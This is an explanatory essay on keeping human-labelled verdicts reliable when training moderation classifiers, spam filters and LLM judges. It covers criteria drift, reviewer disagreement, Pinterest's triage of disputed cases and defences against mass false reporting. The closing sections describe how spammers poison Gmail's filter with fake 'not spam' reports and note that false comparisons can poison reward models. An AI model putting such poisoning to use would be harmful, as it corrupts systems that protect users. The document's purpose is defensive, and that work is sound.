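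Applying one verdict to every matching copy is efficient when thousands of people post the same banned image, but it also multiplies mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly approves an image and 500 matching copies follow, the system wrongly accepts all 501. Reviewers can also mark many items as passed or blocked at once, which makes it easy to include one by accident.

By default, the review page shows only content marked "review" or "block", so the resulting verdicts are selective labels. This also makes wrongly passed content harder to notice than wrongly blocked content. The page stops showing content by default once a reviewer passes it, whereas blocked content can appear again when someone reposts it, and another reviewer may then correct the error.

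Alibaba Cloud lets customers change the setting to include passed content. A customer could then check a random sample of it, but would have to do so promptly because the console keeps results for at most seven days. It would also be sensible to ask a second reviewer before submitting a verdict that will affect many similar items.

### Standards that shift during grading

A reviewer may give different verdicts on equally good outputs without being careless. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals use a tool that generates automated checks for a language model's outputs. Participants marked outputs good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched their marks. Most worked on the same task, extracting the names of people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets.

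Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they decided that only most of the extracted items had to be proper nouns. Another participant had to work out whether "Nike" was an acceptable answer when the tweet said "#Nike". People need criteria to grade outputs but discover some of those criteria only by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

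Reviewers who try to be consistent can hide a change in their standards. One participant twice marked an output as bad to match earlier marks, despite not thinking it was bad. A judge trained on those marks would learn a standard the reviewer no longer held.

Suppose a reviewer fails 30 of the first 100 outputs under a strict rule, then relaxes the rule and would now pass 20 of those 30. If the developer keeps the old verdicts, a judge that applies the new rule perfectly will appear wrong on 20% of the first batch, and retraining it on those verdicts would make it worse.

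One remedy is to let reviewers grade some outputs before they settle the criteria, and then regrade those outputs. One participant suggested starting with at least 20. The developer should also record which version of the criteria each verdict used. To catch later changes, the developer can return old cases to the queue without showing the earlier verdict. If reviewers often reverse their earlier verdicts, their disagreements with the proxy may reflect a new standard instead of a decline in the proxy.

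Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria for judging outputs before people have judged some. Nine people in sessions of about an hour are not enough to show this for every task, and it seems unlikely to be true of tasks like checking arithmetic. But the study is good evidence that criteria written in advance can be incomplete, even when experienced people write them.

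### Telling errors from disagreements

Two careful reviewers can also disagree because the rules allow more than one answer. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit moderators, notes that most computational work assumes each case has one authoritative label, although research on language and culture suggests that disagreement is often inherent. If a developer treats every disagreement of this kind as an error by the proxy, retraining will teach the proxy to imitate whichever reviewer happened to review the case.

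O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, estimated how often this happens at Reddit, where both of them work. They collected 6,760 cases in which a moderation model and a human moderator made different decisions. They then used a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to check whether the first model's decisions followed from the written rules. It classified 19.4% of them as having no basis in the rules and the other 80.6% as defensible, either because a rule clearly supported them or because the rules were ambiguous.

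The second figure probably overstates how well the moderation model performs. Showing that the rules could support a decision is easier than showing that the decision was right, and no person confirmed these judgments in the main analysis. Moderators also know their community's unwritten norms, which its members may want them to enforce. Even so, the result is a good reason to read some disputed cases before counting them all as errors. Agreement can also be misleading, since in about 6% of cases the model and the moderator agreed on a decision that the second model could not justify from the rules.

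Clearer rules settle some of these disputes. O'Herlihy and Català re-examined 37,286 decisions using three versions of one community's rules, from brief to detailed. As the rules became more detailed, the share of cases in which the opposite decision would also have been defensible fell by 10.8 percentage points. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small moderation model whose developers revised each policy until agreement among raters reached at least 0.9. They wanted the model's decisions to depend on the policy text rather than on what people usually find offensive. However, O'Herlihy and Català argue that Reddit keeps some rules general on purpose, because very specific rules create loopholes and need constant rewriting.

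Some disagreements remain even with a detailed policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. One model labelled a post intolerant for its treatment of Christians, while the other labelled it rude for its crude language. When people judged which model had decided better in disputed cases, their agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If they preferred each model about half the time, they agreed on roughly 64% of cases.

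Developers can use such disagreements. Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, scored models separately on cases where people agreed and cases where they did not. Larger models tended to do best when people agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones when people disagreed. A single score would have hidden that difference. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) proposes human review for the cases most likely to divide people. It treats disagreement only as a sign of which cases need attention, though a careless reviewer can produce the same split as a difficult case.

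Pinterest's experts sort some of their disputed cases by cause. When widely viewed posts keep appearing among the flagged ones, the experts decide whether the policy is unclear, a new threat has emerged or the labeller made a mistake. Dobi and colleagues describe a different response to each:

| What the experts find | What Pinterest updates |
|---|---|
| Unclear policy | The policy and the labeller's instructions |
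| New threat | Enforcement and monitoring |
| Labeller's mistake | The test set and the labeller's instructions |

Only the last of these is a straightforward correction to the proxy. If differences of opinion remain, a developer can have someone with authority over the policy decide, or keep every vote and train the classifier to predict how people's votes will split. Recording a two-to-one vote as "fail" would discard the fact that a third of the reviewers disagreed.

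### False reports to spam filters

Spam filters learn partly from users, who have no training as reviewers and sometimes have a reason to lie. In 2007, Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explained in *The War Against Spam* that clicks on Gmail's "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons helped determine each sender's reputation and gave Google's software examples for learning new filtering rules.

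Honest users cause problems when they don't report a filter's mistakes. If only 100 of 1,000 recipients report a new kind of spam, counting every unreported message as good adds 900 wrong labels to the training data. Good messages in the spam folder are even less likely to be corrected, because many people rarely look there. Taylor and colleagues used several rules of thumb to choose training examples, and recommended methods that learn from a few labelled messages and many unlabelled ones.

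Some spammers submit false reports so that a filter that learns from them will accept more spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. People also submit false complaints to harm others, as when a group left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017.

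The first defence is to limit each reporter's influence. Suppose 10,000 honest users each submit one report, and 50 dishonest accounts submit 1,000 each. Without a limit, 83% of the reports are false. A limit of five reports per account reduces that to 2.4%. Bursztein also suggests giving less weight to each further report from an account. If each report counts half as much as the one before, an account's total influence stays below that of two full reports.

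Per-account limits are weaker against someone who controls many accounts, so a platform also has to judge whether reports are authentic. Bursztein advises platforms to combine a report with other evidence before imposing any penalty. Alibaba Cloud's automatic reuse of decisions is safer in this respect, because the verdicts come from the customer's own reviewers and not from the public.

A second defence is to test the effect of the new labels before accepting them. The developer trains a new filter on the latest reports but keeps using the old one to make the actual decisions. Both filters process the same messages, and staff examine the ones they classify differently. If the new filter passes thousands of messages from senders with bad reputations, the reports should be investigated. Showing the new filter's decisions to a small share of users, or running the filter on past messages, can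 reveal the same problem.

Like a revised judge, the new filter should also have to pass a fixed test set, in this case one made up of known spam and legitimate mail. If a developer compared each filter only with the previous one and tolerated a loss of half a percentage point each time, ten updates could add up to a five-point loss without any comparison failing. A fixed set would show the total loss, but user reports must not be allowed to change it.

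Honest corrections can also fail these tests. A filter that has learned to recognise a new type of spam will differ sharply from its predecessor, and may contradict old labels that were wrong. Trusted reviewers should therefore look at the messages affected by a large change, rather than have the update rejected automatically. Preference data for reward models carries the same risk, because deliberately false comparisons can teach a reward model to favour the wrong answers.
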